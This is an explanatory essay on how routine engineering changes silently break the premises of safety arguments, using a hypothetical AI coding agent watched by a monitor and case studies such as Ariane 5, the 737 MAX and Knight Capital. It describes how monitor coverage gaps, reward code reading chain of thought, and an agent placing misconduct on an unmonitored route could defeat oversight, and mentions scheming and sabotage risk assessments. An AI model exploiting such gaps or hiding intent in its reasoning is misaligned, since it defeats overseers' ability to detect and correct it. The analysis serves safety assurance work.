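# How routine engineering changes silently invalidate the premises of safety arguments

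## Safety arguments and the premises they rest on

A safety argument uses evidence and premises to support the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written such arguments for decades, and AI companies have begun to write them for their models. Each argument depends on facts that engineers can change in routine work, such as which version of a program is running or what a log contains. An engineer who changes one of these facts to fix a bug or save money may unknowingly invalidate a premise, and the organisation then continues to assert a conclusion it can no longer support.

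### What a safety argument contains

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give an example from British trains. A buzzer in the driver's cab sounds when the train passes a signal at danger. The claim is that the train is acceptably safe, and part of the evidence might be a set of tests in which the buzzer sounded when it should. The tests support the claim only if drivers take notice of the buzzer. This is a premise, a statement about the system or its surroundings that has to be true for the argument to hold. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the argument no longer holds even though the buzzer still works and the train has not changed.

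The drivers' attention is a load-bearing premise, meaning that its failure would change the conclusion or how confident anyone should be in it. The people who wrote the argument might never have stated this premise.

A safety case is a safety argument written out in full, with its evidence and the conditions under which its claim holds (its scope). The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), covers safety "for a given application in a given environment", so a safety case for a helicopter on coastal patrol gives no assurance about the same helicopter in a desert.

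*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before then, and for some time after in other industries, assurance mostly meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made developers think about the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

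### Goal Structuring Notation

When a safety argument runs to a few hundred pages of prose, it is hard to see which statements support which. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way to draw the argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle. The smaller claims that support it go below it, and circles below those point to evidence such as test reports. A parallelogram between two levels explains the reasoning that connects them.

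Lines with hollow arrowheads connect the claims to what they take for granted. A context element limits the scope, for instance by naming the list of hazards the argument covers. An assumption, drawn as an oval marked "A", is a statement that the argument's author has deliberately left without evidence. In one of SCSC's examples, the argument is that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard, and the assumption is that all credible hazards have been identified.

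Under the standard, an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim, so the author need not repeat it lower down. This keeps the diagram readable, but an entire branch can then depend on a single oval. An engineer who looks only at the part of the diagram about her own component may never see that oval.

Premises can therefore appear as lower-level claims with evidence under them, as bare assumptions, or as context, where they look like background description. SCSC cautions that the notation only documents an argument and does not establish that it is true. Kelly and McDermid, who discussed the matter with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, found that many existing safety cases left assumptions implicit and treated context as common knowledge. Anyone who wanted to know whether a change mattered first had to work out what had been left unstated.

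### Why engineers call a safety case a living document

Developers usually write the safety argument before the system goes into operation. It rests on predictions of failure rates and human behaviour, so it will almost certainly need updating even if nobody modifies the system, as Kelly and McDermid observe. They want engineers to maintain it as a "living argument" that always gives a correct account of the system's safety.

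The UK Ministry of Defence gives the same instruction in its official guidance, which describes the safety case as "a live set of documentation" and lists changes that should prompt a revision. The list includes structural modifications that affect safety, but also a new role for the equipment, a new activity connected with it, and the contracting-out of safety management. Staff should keep trying to refute the argument throughout the system's life. If new evidence undermines a step they had accepted, they should question the whole case, and may have to take the system out of service. The ministry also suggests keeping the assumptions in a separate list, which people with direct knowledge of the subject can review long before the full report is ready.

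The older industries set a good standard for AI companies, but they have often failed to meet it themselves. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, repeated his criticisms in a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He spoke of "archaeological documentary exercises", audits that examined only process, and safety cases that served as decorative "shelf-ware".

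### What AI companies publish

The safety framework, a company-wide policy for finding and handling severe risks, is the broadest of the AI companies' documents. Several developers have published one since 2023, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks differ in where they set their risk thresholds and how often they require tests. A framework is a plan that covers every advanced model the company makes. Buhl and colleagues distinguish it from a safety case, which concerns one system and must also explain why following the plan would keep that system's risk acceptable.

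A company publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes a single underlying model that the company releases in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A safety claim about one form need not hold for the other, so identifying which system an argument is about takes some care.

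Risk reports come closest to a safety argument in the older sense. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own initiative. Anthropic (2025) weighed the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the company's safeguards, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now commits the company to publishing such a report every three to six months, with its evidence, its safeguards and its reasoning about the overall level of risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August 2026 report raised the estimated risk from misalignment, roughly the danger of a model acting against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The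 research organisation GovAI welcomed the reports for their transparency but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rest largely on what the company says about itself.

Full safety cases for AI systems mostly exist as sketches. A 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers a trillion-parameter model open to anyone with a free account. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. Its stated assumptions allow for one year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new case.

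Google DeepMind has published a more developed argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a good grasp of its own situation, and that tests on stand-in tasks indicate Gemini lacks at least one of these. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett and colleagues praised the argument's clarity, then checked it for what reviewers in other industries expect. They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind also had not stated what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. Readers need these details to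 judge whether a recent engineering change affects the argument.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the AI literature more broadly for treating the safety case as a justification for release, in which the system is considered safe because the developer tested it at the end and found nothing wrong. They argue that aerospace engineers call an engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and that they maintain the safety case until the engine leaves service. The AI work that Feakins and colleagues surveyed mentions monitoring after release but gives little attention to the rest of the system's life, before or after release.

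This criticism applies more to the research papers than to risk reports, which Anthropic writes on a schedule rather than for each launch. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it has described, or else to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later report. If a safeguard lapses the week after a report is published, the lapse could go without public mention for months, and Anthropic can only report lapses that someone has noticed.

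### A coding agent as a running example

Published safety arguments are long and parts of them are secret, so an invented example is easier to analyze. It still requires a few technical terms.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run programs. Much of its training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Reward code means the programs and grading models that calculate the score. Before it answers or acts, the model writes reasoning text, called its chain of thought, which people can read for signs of bad intent. A monitor is a program or second model that reads the agent's activity and flags misconduct. Its recall is the share of real misconduct cases that it flags.

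Now suppose that a company lets such an agent work on its internal software, including the software that trains its next model. The company claims that there is a low risk of the agent doing serious damage unnoticed. It has two main pieces of evidence. In several hundred test tasks the agent sabotaged nothing, and its chains of thought contained no plan to do so. And when staff planted 200 examples of misconduct in the agent's records, the monitor flagged 180, a recall of 90 percent. To get from this evidence to the claim, the company relies on four premises:

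1. **Reward code:** the reward code never sees the chain of thought.
2. **Monitor coverage:** the monitor, with its measured recall, reads all of the agent's traffic.
3. **Same model:** the model in service is the model that the company tested.
4. **Same tools:** the agent uses only the tools it had in the tests.

The worry behind this claim is real. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined, among other dangers, the possibility that a model would plant back doors in code or poison the training data of later models. For comparison, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp and lists what the case relies on but does not itself assure. The list includes the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent, because RobotCorp vouches only for the version it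 has configured.

A safety argument depends on a premise if the conclusion would be undermined were that premise false and everything else unchanged. The company's document may also record that the monitor runs on servers in Oregon, but moving them to Ohio would not affect the conclusion. If any of the four listed premises were false, the conclusion would be undermined.

The share of misconduct that the company catches is the share of traffic its monitor reads multiplied by the monitor's recall. With full coverage and a recall of 0.9, the company catches 90 percent. If a new service sends 30 percent of the traffic along a route that the monitor does not read, the company catches 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, and the share it misses rises from 10 percent to 37 percent. This calculation assumes that misconduct is spread evenly across the traffic, but an agent that had worked out which route was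 unmonitored could put all of its misconduct there.

The reward-code premise differs in that its failure can remove the company's grounds for confidence without making the agent any more dangerous. Suppose a grading model reads the chain of thought and marks down attempts in which the reasoning looks suspicious. The agent can then raise its score by changing what it writes without changing what it does. After such training, a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of good intentions. If the monitor relies on that text, the recall figure also becomes less reliable, because the planted examples may no longer resemble real misconduct. Two AI companies have violated the reward-code premise in their own training.

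The company took all its measurements on one version of the model, so its safety argument depends heavily on the premise that the model is still the same. A replacement might behave better, but the company would have no evidence either way, and it would also have to measure recall again. Firms that rent a model from a supplier have even less control. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, the supplier may update the model without their involvement.

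An agent's tools limit how much harm it can do. If it could only edit files and run programs in an isolated environment during testing, the results show how it behaves under those limits. If engineers later give it a tool that sends code straight to customers, a bad edit that a colleague would have caught in review can reach the public. The claim that the agent is low risk may then be false, even though the agent itself has not changed.

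In Goal Structuring Notation, the monitor's recall would be a claim supported by a test report. The model version and the list of tools would probably be recorded as context, and the rule about reward code as an assumption, unless somebody had checked it. Different people are also likely to be responsible for the four premises. Training engineers write the reward code, an infrastructure team routes the traffic, another team chooses the model version, and almost anyone may add a tool. They can all do this work without opening the safety case.

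## What counts as silent erosion, and how fast it builds up

A premise in the coding-agent example can fail for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. Silent erosion is the failure in which all of the following are true:

1. The premise was true when the company accepted the safety argument.
2. Somebody later made a change for another purpose, and the change made the premise false.
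3. No alarm followed, so the people responsible for the argument did not find out.
4. The company still asserts the claim.

Suppose that in March the infrastructure team moves 30 percent of the agent's traffic to a faster, cheaper service, and the monitor does not read traffic on the new route. In June an accountant asks why the monitor's bill has dropped, and the safety team discovers the gap. For three months the company has kept saying that it catches 90 percent of misconduct, when it was catching 63 percent.

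Those three months are the exposure interval, the time between a premise becoming false and someone finding out. The person who finds out has to know that the argument depends on the premise. If a network engineer had noticed in April that the new route bypassed the monitor, but hadn't realized that this affected the argument, the interval would have continued.

### Borderline cases

If some overnight jobs had already bypassed the monitor when the company wrote its safety case, the claim would be just as wrong, but nothing would have eroded, because the premise was never true. Watching for changes would not have caught the error. The company would have needed a better review at the start.

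The infrastructure team may instead have asked for two weeks without monitoring while it moved the traffic, and the head of safety agreed in writing. This is a known exception, because the company has accepted the risk, perhaps unwisely, and can adjust its claim for those two weeks. But waivers have premises too, and if the move drags on until August and nobody looks at the waiver again, silent erosion begins on the day it expires.

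Silent erosion differs from deliberate weakening in what the person making the change knows. A manager who is tired of false alarms might make the monitor less sensitive, realise that its recall will fall, and still leave the recall figure of 90 percent in the safety case. That is misrepresentation, and a check that the same manager controls will not stop it. Another manager might make the same change without knowing that the safety case mentions recall. Only the second manager has caused silent erosion.

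Growth in a model's capability is harder to classify. Suppose the safety case also relies on the agent being too poor a programmer to hide a back door from a human reviewer, and the company then trains a better programmer because its customers want one. Everyone expects the new model to be more capable and knows that it needs testing, so if the tests miss the new skill, that is a testing failure rather than silent erosion. The classification is less clear when capability rises as a by-product. An engineer might double the amount of text the agent can keep in view so that it makes fewer mistakes on long tasks, but the change could also let it carry out a longer deception, and it counts as silent erosion if nobody repeats the tests.

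Evidence can also go stale while the statement it supports remains true. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat point out in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* that, after a change, test results may reflect an old version of the system or old assumptions about how people use it. If the company replaced the agent's model, the monitor's measured recall would be stale even if the true figure were still 90 percent.

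### Three older accounts of drift

Sociologists and safety engineers have studied similar failures for decades. Three of their best-known accounts explain different things, though people often use them interchangeably.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain how competent people can see a warning sign many times and stop treating it as one. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. They repeated this reasoning when later flights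 came back with more damage, and came to expect what they had once considered an anomaly. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's procedures.

The O-ring damage was not silent by the definition above, because engineers recorded it, discussed it and formally accepted it. It is closer to the known exception. Vaughan's mechanism matters for AI companies after somebody has noticed a problem, for instance if staff find unmonitored traffic every few weeks and come to regard it as normal.

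Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, wrote *Friendly Fire* (2000) about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The fighter pilots understood that no friendly aircraft would enter the area before they had swept it, but the helicopter crews had become used to flying in earlier. Snook calls this "practical drift", in which each unit gradually replaces the written procedure with whatever works locally. The drift does little harm while the units work apart, but it becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on one another, because each acts as though the others were still following the original rules.

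Snook's account is the closest of the three to silent erosion, because it explains how one group's ordinary work can make another group's beliefs false. Like the fighter pilots, the safety team at the AI company relies on an arrangement that other people have since changed for sensible reasons of their own.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation for why such changes tend to make systems less safe. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes workers who can do their jobs in many ways, within limits set by cost, workload and safety. Managers press for lower costs, people look for ways to save effort, and everyday variation gives them many chances to experiment. Work is therefore likely to migrate steadily towards the boundary of safe operation. One of his examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes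 excess loads, excess passengers, time pressure, and a transfer to a port where the crew had to dock differently. Separate departments and firms had made these decisions, each trying to save money, and none could see how they combined.

Neither Vaughan nor Snook makes this tendency for changes to interfere with safeguards central to the explanation. It is relevant to AI because monitoring costs money and slows agents down, so an engineer looking for savings is more likely to interfere with a safeguard than one who picked changes at random.

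All three accounts describe behaviour that shifts gradually. In software, a single well-tested change can invalidate a premise in an afternoon, without the engineer breaking a rule or seeing a warning. This could happen even at an AI company with an excellent safety culture, in the sense that Vaughan's readers usually intend.

### Why nobody notices

Four conditions make it likely that the loss of a premise will go unnoticed.

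Kelly and McDermid observe that a minor change in how people use a system can look innocuous and still have a significant effect on the safety argument. If the premise it affects was never written down, a reviewer who suspects a problem has nothing to compare the change with.

A written premise may have no owner. At the AI company, one team is responsible for the monitor's recall and another for the network. The premise that all of the agent's traffic passes through the monitor involves both teams' work, so each may reasonably assume that the other is responsible for it.

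There may also be no link between the premise and the code. An engineer who edits a routing file sees the tests and comments attached to that file, but the safety case is in a different document, probably in a different department. Jaradat and colleagues warn that a developer who doesn't understand these dependencies well "might not notice that a change has compromised system safety". Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose developers reused code from Ariane 4 without re-examining its assumptions. Dependencies would be easier to trace if the safety argument mirrored the design, with one part for each component. Jaradat and colleagues consider this impractical, partly because the division of work within an organisation also affects how people structure the argument.

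Finally, the loss may cause no visible malfunction. This matters most, because a premise whose failure crashes the program will not stay false for long, even if nobody wrote it down. Safeguards rarely fail so visibly. Rasmussen explains that when a system has several layers of defence, violating one "has no immediate, visible effect". The other layers still prevent the accident that would have exposed the gap.

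When an agent's traffic bypasses the monitor, the agent responds faster and costs less to run. The monitor also raises fewer flags because it reads less, and staff may mistake this for better behavior by the agent.

### A simple model of the rate

The following model illustrates how quickly these losses could add up. Its rates are hypothetical, and it assumes that premises fail independently.

Suppose a safety argument has ten premises, all true at the start, and ordinary engineering work has a 2 percent chance of breaking any given premise each week. A premise then lasts about a year on average. The chance that one premise survives twelve weeks is 0.98¹², or 78 percent, but the chance that all ten survive is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9 percent. An argument that was correct in January would probably contain at least one false premise by April, even though any given premise would probably still be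 true.

In practice people find and repair some of the failures. Suppose they restore each premise as soon as they discover it is false. At 2 percent a week, a premise holds for an average of 50 weeks before it breaks, then stays false for the exposure interval. If that interval averages 20 weeks, the premise is true for 50 weeks out of every 70, or 71 percent of the time. All ten premises are true together only (50/70)¹⁰ of the time, or about 3.5 percent. If people find each failure within a week on average, all ten are true together (50/51)¹⁰ of the time, or about 82 percent.

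The table shows the share of time that all ten premises hold, at this rate of breakage and at 2.5 times that rate.

| Average exposure interval | 2% chance of breaking per week | 5% chance of breaking per week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 weeks | 46% | 16% |
| 1 week | 82% | 61% |
| 1 day | 97% | 93% |

In this model, the result depends on the rate at which premises break multiplied by the exposure interval. If a company makes changes five times as fast and breaks premises in proportion, it has to find the failures in a fifth of the time to keep the result the same. It could instead make breakages rarer, but that would mean slowing down or scrutinising every change, whereas faster detection lets engineers work as before.

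Periodic reviews do poorly by this measure. If a company checked all ten premises only when it wrote a quarterly risk report, all ten would hold about a third of the time. With a report every six months, that would fall to about a fifth.

These figures are too pessimistic because they assume that premises break independently. One large change, such as a move to a new cloud provider, can break several premises at once, and when failures cluster, the periods in which every premise holds are longer. In the extreme case where all ten premises always broke together, the chance of all ten holding for twelve weeks would be 78 percent instead of 9 percent, but any failure would invalidate all of them.

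### Whether a margin of safety solves the problem

An engineer might object that none of this matters much because a sound safety argument has some margin. Bridges can carry more than their rated load, and a careful company does not rely on a single monitor.

The objection is partly right. Suppose human reviewers at the AI company catch half of the misconduct that the monitor misses. With full coverage, 5 percent of misconduct escapes both. After the network change, the monitor misses 37 percent, and about 18 percent escapes both. If the company's claim required only that less than 20 percent escape, it would still be true. The argument would not depend on full coverage, as long as everything else stayed the same.

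But the reviewers' manager is also under pressure to save time. Suppose she has them read only one change in five, so that they now catch 10 percent of what the monitor misses. If the monitor still read everything, 9 percent of misconduct would escape, comfortably within the limit. With both changes, 33 percent escapes. Each team's change was acceptable on its own, but neither team knew that the other had used up the margin. As Rasmussen points out about layered defences in general, how far one person can safely go depends on what other people have done to the other layers.

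Suppose the argument in the ten-premise model has a margin, so that it remains sound with any one premise false. With a one-week exposure interval, the margin raises the share of time the argument is sound from 82 to 98 percent. With a 20-week interval, the share rises only from 3.5 to 17 percent, because on average nearly three of the ten premises are false at any moment. A margin is therefore valuable to a company that finds its failures quickly, but is not enough for one that finds them slowly.

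Rasmussen also argues that when designers add a safety margin, people tend to adapt until they are working near the boundary again. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in a simulation, where organisations under pressure to improve performance end up "flirting with the margin". The simulation is based on Rasmussen's own description, so it shows that his account is coherent, but real organisations may behave differently. Rasmussen would prefer to make the boundary visible to the people working near it, because he thinks operating close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a wide margin that wears away unpredictably.

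A margin also helps little when the lost premise undermines the measurements behind it. For example, if the reward code has been reading the chain of thought, the company may be unable to trust the recall figure it would use to calculate the remaining margin.

### How much code AI companies are changing

How often premises break presumably depends on how many changes engineers make, and the volume of code at AI companies has grown greatly. AI Brief's *Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code* (2026) reports that before February 2025, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its production systems. By May 2026 the share was above 80 percent, a figure that Salvatico's *Claude já escreve 80% do código da Anthropic e assusta a empresa* (2026) also reports.

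Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, followed on 26 October and put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 percent. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, noted that the company did not specify what counts as a contribution. An amended version, which Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes, reports that the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

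AI Brief gives a much smaller multiple for May, when the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figures cover different months, and a few engineers running many agents can raise the average far above the typical engineer's output. Something similar happened at Honeycomb, a company that sells tools for observing running software. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change) reports that the median engineer's output grew by about 45 percent after February 2026, while the most productive engineers' output grew far more.

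Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic cautioned when it published its figures for May. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which discusses an earlier claim by the company, argues that AI makes low-value code easy to produce, so engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI writes 90 percent of the code. This is a good reason to discount the figures as a measure of progress, but a weaker reason to discount them as a measure of risk to safety premises, because a throwaway script can send traffic around a monitor as effectively as an important new feature can.

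One change may contain ten lines or ten thousand, and most changes have nothing to do with any safety argument, so the increase doesn't show that Anthropic's premises now break 45 times as often. But the growth in volume makes human review harder. If Anthropic's engineers divided all the new code among themselves and read every line, each would have to read more than 45 times as much per day as in 2024.

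Honeycomb reports that its engineers' output of changes rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. The company had about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026, and 53 in the second, which is 2.9 times the 2024 level. Honeycomb concludes that incidents have grown roughly in line with the volume of change. These figures cover one company over two quarters, and it reorganised its teams and hired new engineers during the same period. If changes that silently break premises have increased in the same proportion, the right-hand column of the table is the more realistic one, but an incident count cannot confirm that increase because it includes only failures that somebody noticed.

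In four weeks of June 2026, an automated agent at Honeycomb wrote 70 of the changes that reached the main codebase, about 8 percent of the total, without a person helping to write them. An engineer still had to request each change, and people were still involved in review. The reviewer may be the only person in a position to recognise that such a change affects a safety premise.

According to Europa Press, Anthropic has warned investors that it may recognise a sharp acceleration in the pace of development only after it has happened, because the data it uses to judge that pace arrives late. By then, any safety argument that assumed the old pace would have been out of date for some time.

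## Accidents and outages caused by changes that broke an unchecked assumption

Official inquiries are the best source on how a routine change breaks a premise, because investigators can read the code, question the engineers and reconstruct events to a fraction of a second. Four well-documented cases come from rocketry, aviation, share trading and internet infrastructure. In each case, people relied on an assumption about their system that they had not properly checked and that was false by the time the system failed, though not all of the companies had written a formal safety argument.

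### Ariane 5: guidance software from an older rocket

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer that measures how the rocket is moving. Ariane 5 carried two such units with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, an older rocket still in service.

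Part of the software aligned the unit with gravity and north while the rocket stood on the launch pad. It calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The software converted this number from a format that can hold very large values to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The premise was that the horizontal bias would never get that high.

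The premise held on Ariane 4 by a wide margin. The engineers had searched for conversions that might overflow, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80 percent, believing that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Inquiry Board found that nobody had fully analysed what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off.

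Engineers then put the unit on Ariane 5, which accelerates harder at the start than Ariane 4 and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The danger came from this new trajectory, not from any edit to the alignment code.

The alignment routine served no purpose once Ariane 5 had left the ground, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier models, keeping the routine running avoided a possible wait of 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment after a late pause in the countdown. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The Board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

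Review and testing at several levels missed the problem. The source code did not directly state why the three variables were left unprotected, and the Board concluded that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions but never for that trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced both units with software stand-ins. They had planned to use the real electronics but reversed that decision in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

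About 37 seconds into the sequence, the horizontal bias passed the limit and the backup unit's computer shut down. The active unit's computer shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then received diagnostic data from the active unit, treated it as flight measurements, and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket, which triggered its self-destruct system. The backup unit protected well against random hardware faults, but it had the same design error as the active unit.

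The Board was confident that a ground test using Ariane 5's predicted flight data would have exposed the error. In such a test, engineers feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduces the rocket's rotation. After the accident, engineers simulated the flight with the actual trajectory, and the software failed in the same way. They could also have caught the error with less work by comparing a written list of the unit's operating limits with the new trajectory. The Board recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and give the documents justifying the code as much attention as the code.

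### Boeing 737 MAX: a flight-control function with more authority

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). In both crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS is software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed it to act only when a pilot was flying by hand, with the flaps up and the nose high relative to the airflow.

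Boeing's engineers classed unintended movement of the stabiliser by MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". They also assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would respond within three seconds. The safety of the design depended on a crew being able to cope with an unintended activation.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per command to 2.5 degrees. KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, concluded this in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, which AirInsight quotes. After these changes, a false activation could push the nose down further and could happen in more phases of flight.

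The hazard rating made the problem harder to find. Because the rating was only "major", Boeing did not have to analyse the failure as rigorously as it would have under a higher rating. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing did not try the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or examine what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake several times. Those tests were the most likely to show that the rating was too low.

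The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the enlargement of MCAS to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told investigators that they did not, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA also relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from an earlier model. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to The Columbian's report on the same investigation. An international panel of regulators found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, Reuters reported.

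In the first crash, the Lion Air flight of 29 October 2018, the pilots took longer than three seconds to respond and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. Boeing told AIN (2020) that it then changed the software so that MCAS could not activate repeatedly or on a signal from only one sensor.

The accidents might not have happened if raising the limit on a flight-control function had required reopening its hazard assessment. The reassessment would have had to include simulator tests at full authority, with repeated activations and pilots who did not know what to expect. This remedy is less certain than the Ariane test, because a crew that expects a fault in a simulator may handle it better than a crew taken by surprise.

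The case is also only partly an example of silent erosion. Enlarging MCAS weakened a premise, but the three-second assumption may never have been realistic for a confused crew, and that problem called for a better review at the start. In the view of the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, some of the silence was also culpable. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, as well as the engineers' faulty assumptions.

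### Knight Capital: one server without the new software

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its own trading for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), contains most of the details. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

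Knight sent orders to the market through a program called SMARS, which split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program because another application needed it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Knight's safety depended on Power Peg never running, because once switched on it would have kept sending child orders indefinitely.

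In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old activation flag, which could be set to "yes" on an order. Once the old code was gone, "yes" would start the new function. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of SMARS's eight servers, where "yes" would still start Power Peg.

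No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation, and nobody did. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff messages that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, while there was still time to find the mistake. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. The staff had not taken in the warning at all, so this was different from normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a warning they know about.

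When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders and sent out millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each parent order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It eventually lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

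The SEC judged that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missing code and prevented the incident. Retesting Power Peg in 2005, seven years before the incident, could have revealed that the counter no longer worked. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That comparison could have stopped the trading within moments, although it would not have prevented the fault.

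A federal rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls were adequate, and the chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012. The compliance staff's original assessment had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so the certificate gave little assurance about the part of the system that failed.

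### Cloudflare: a permissions change and an oversized file

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had its worst outage since 2019. The chief executive's account from the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), traces the outage to a product that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot.

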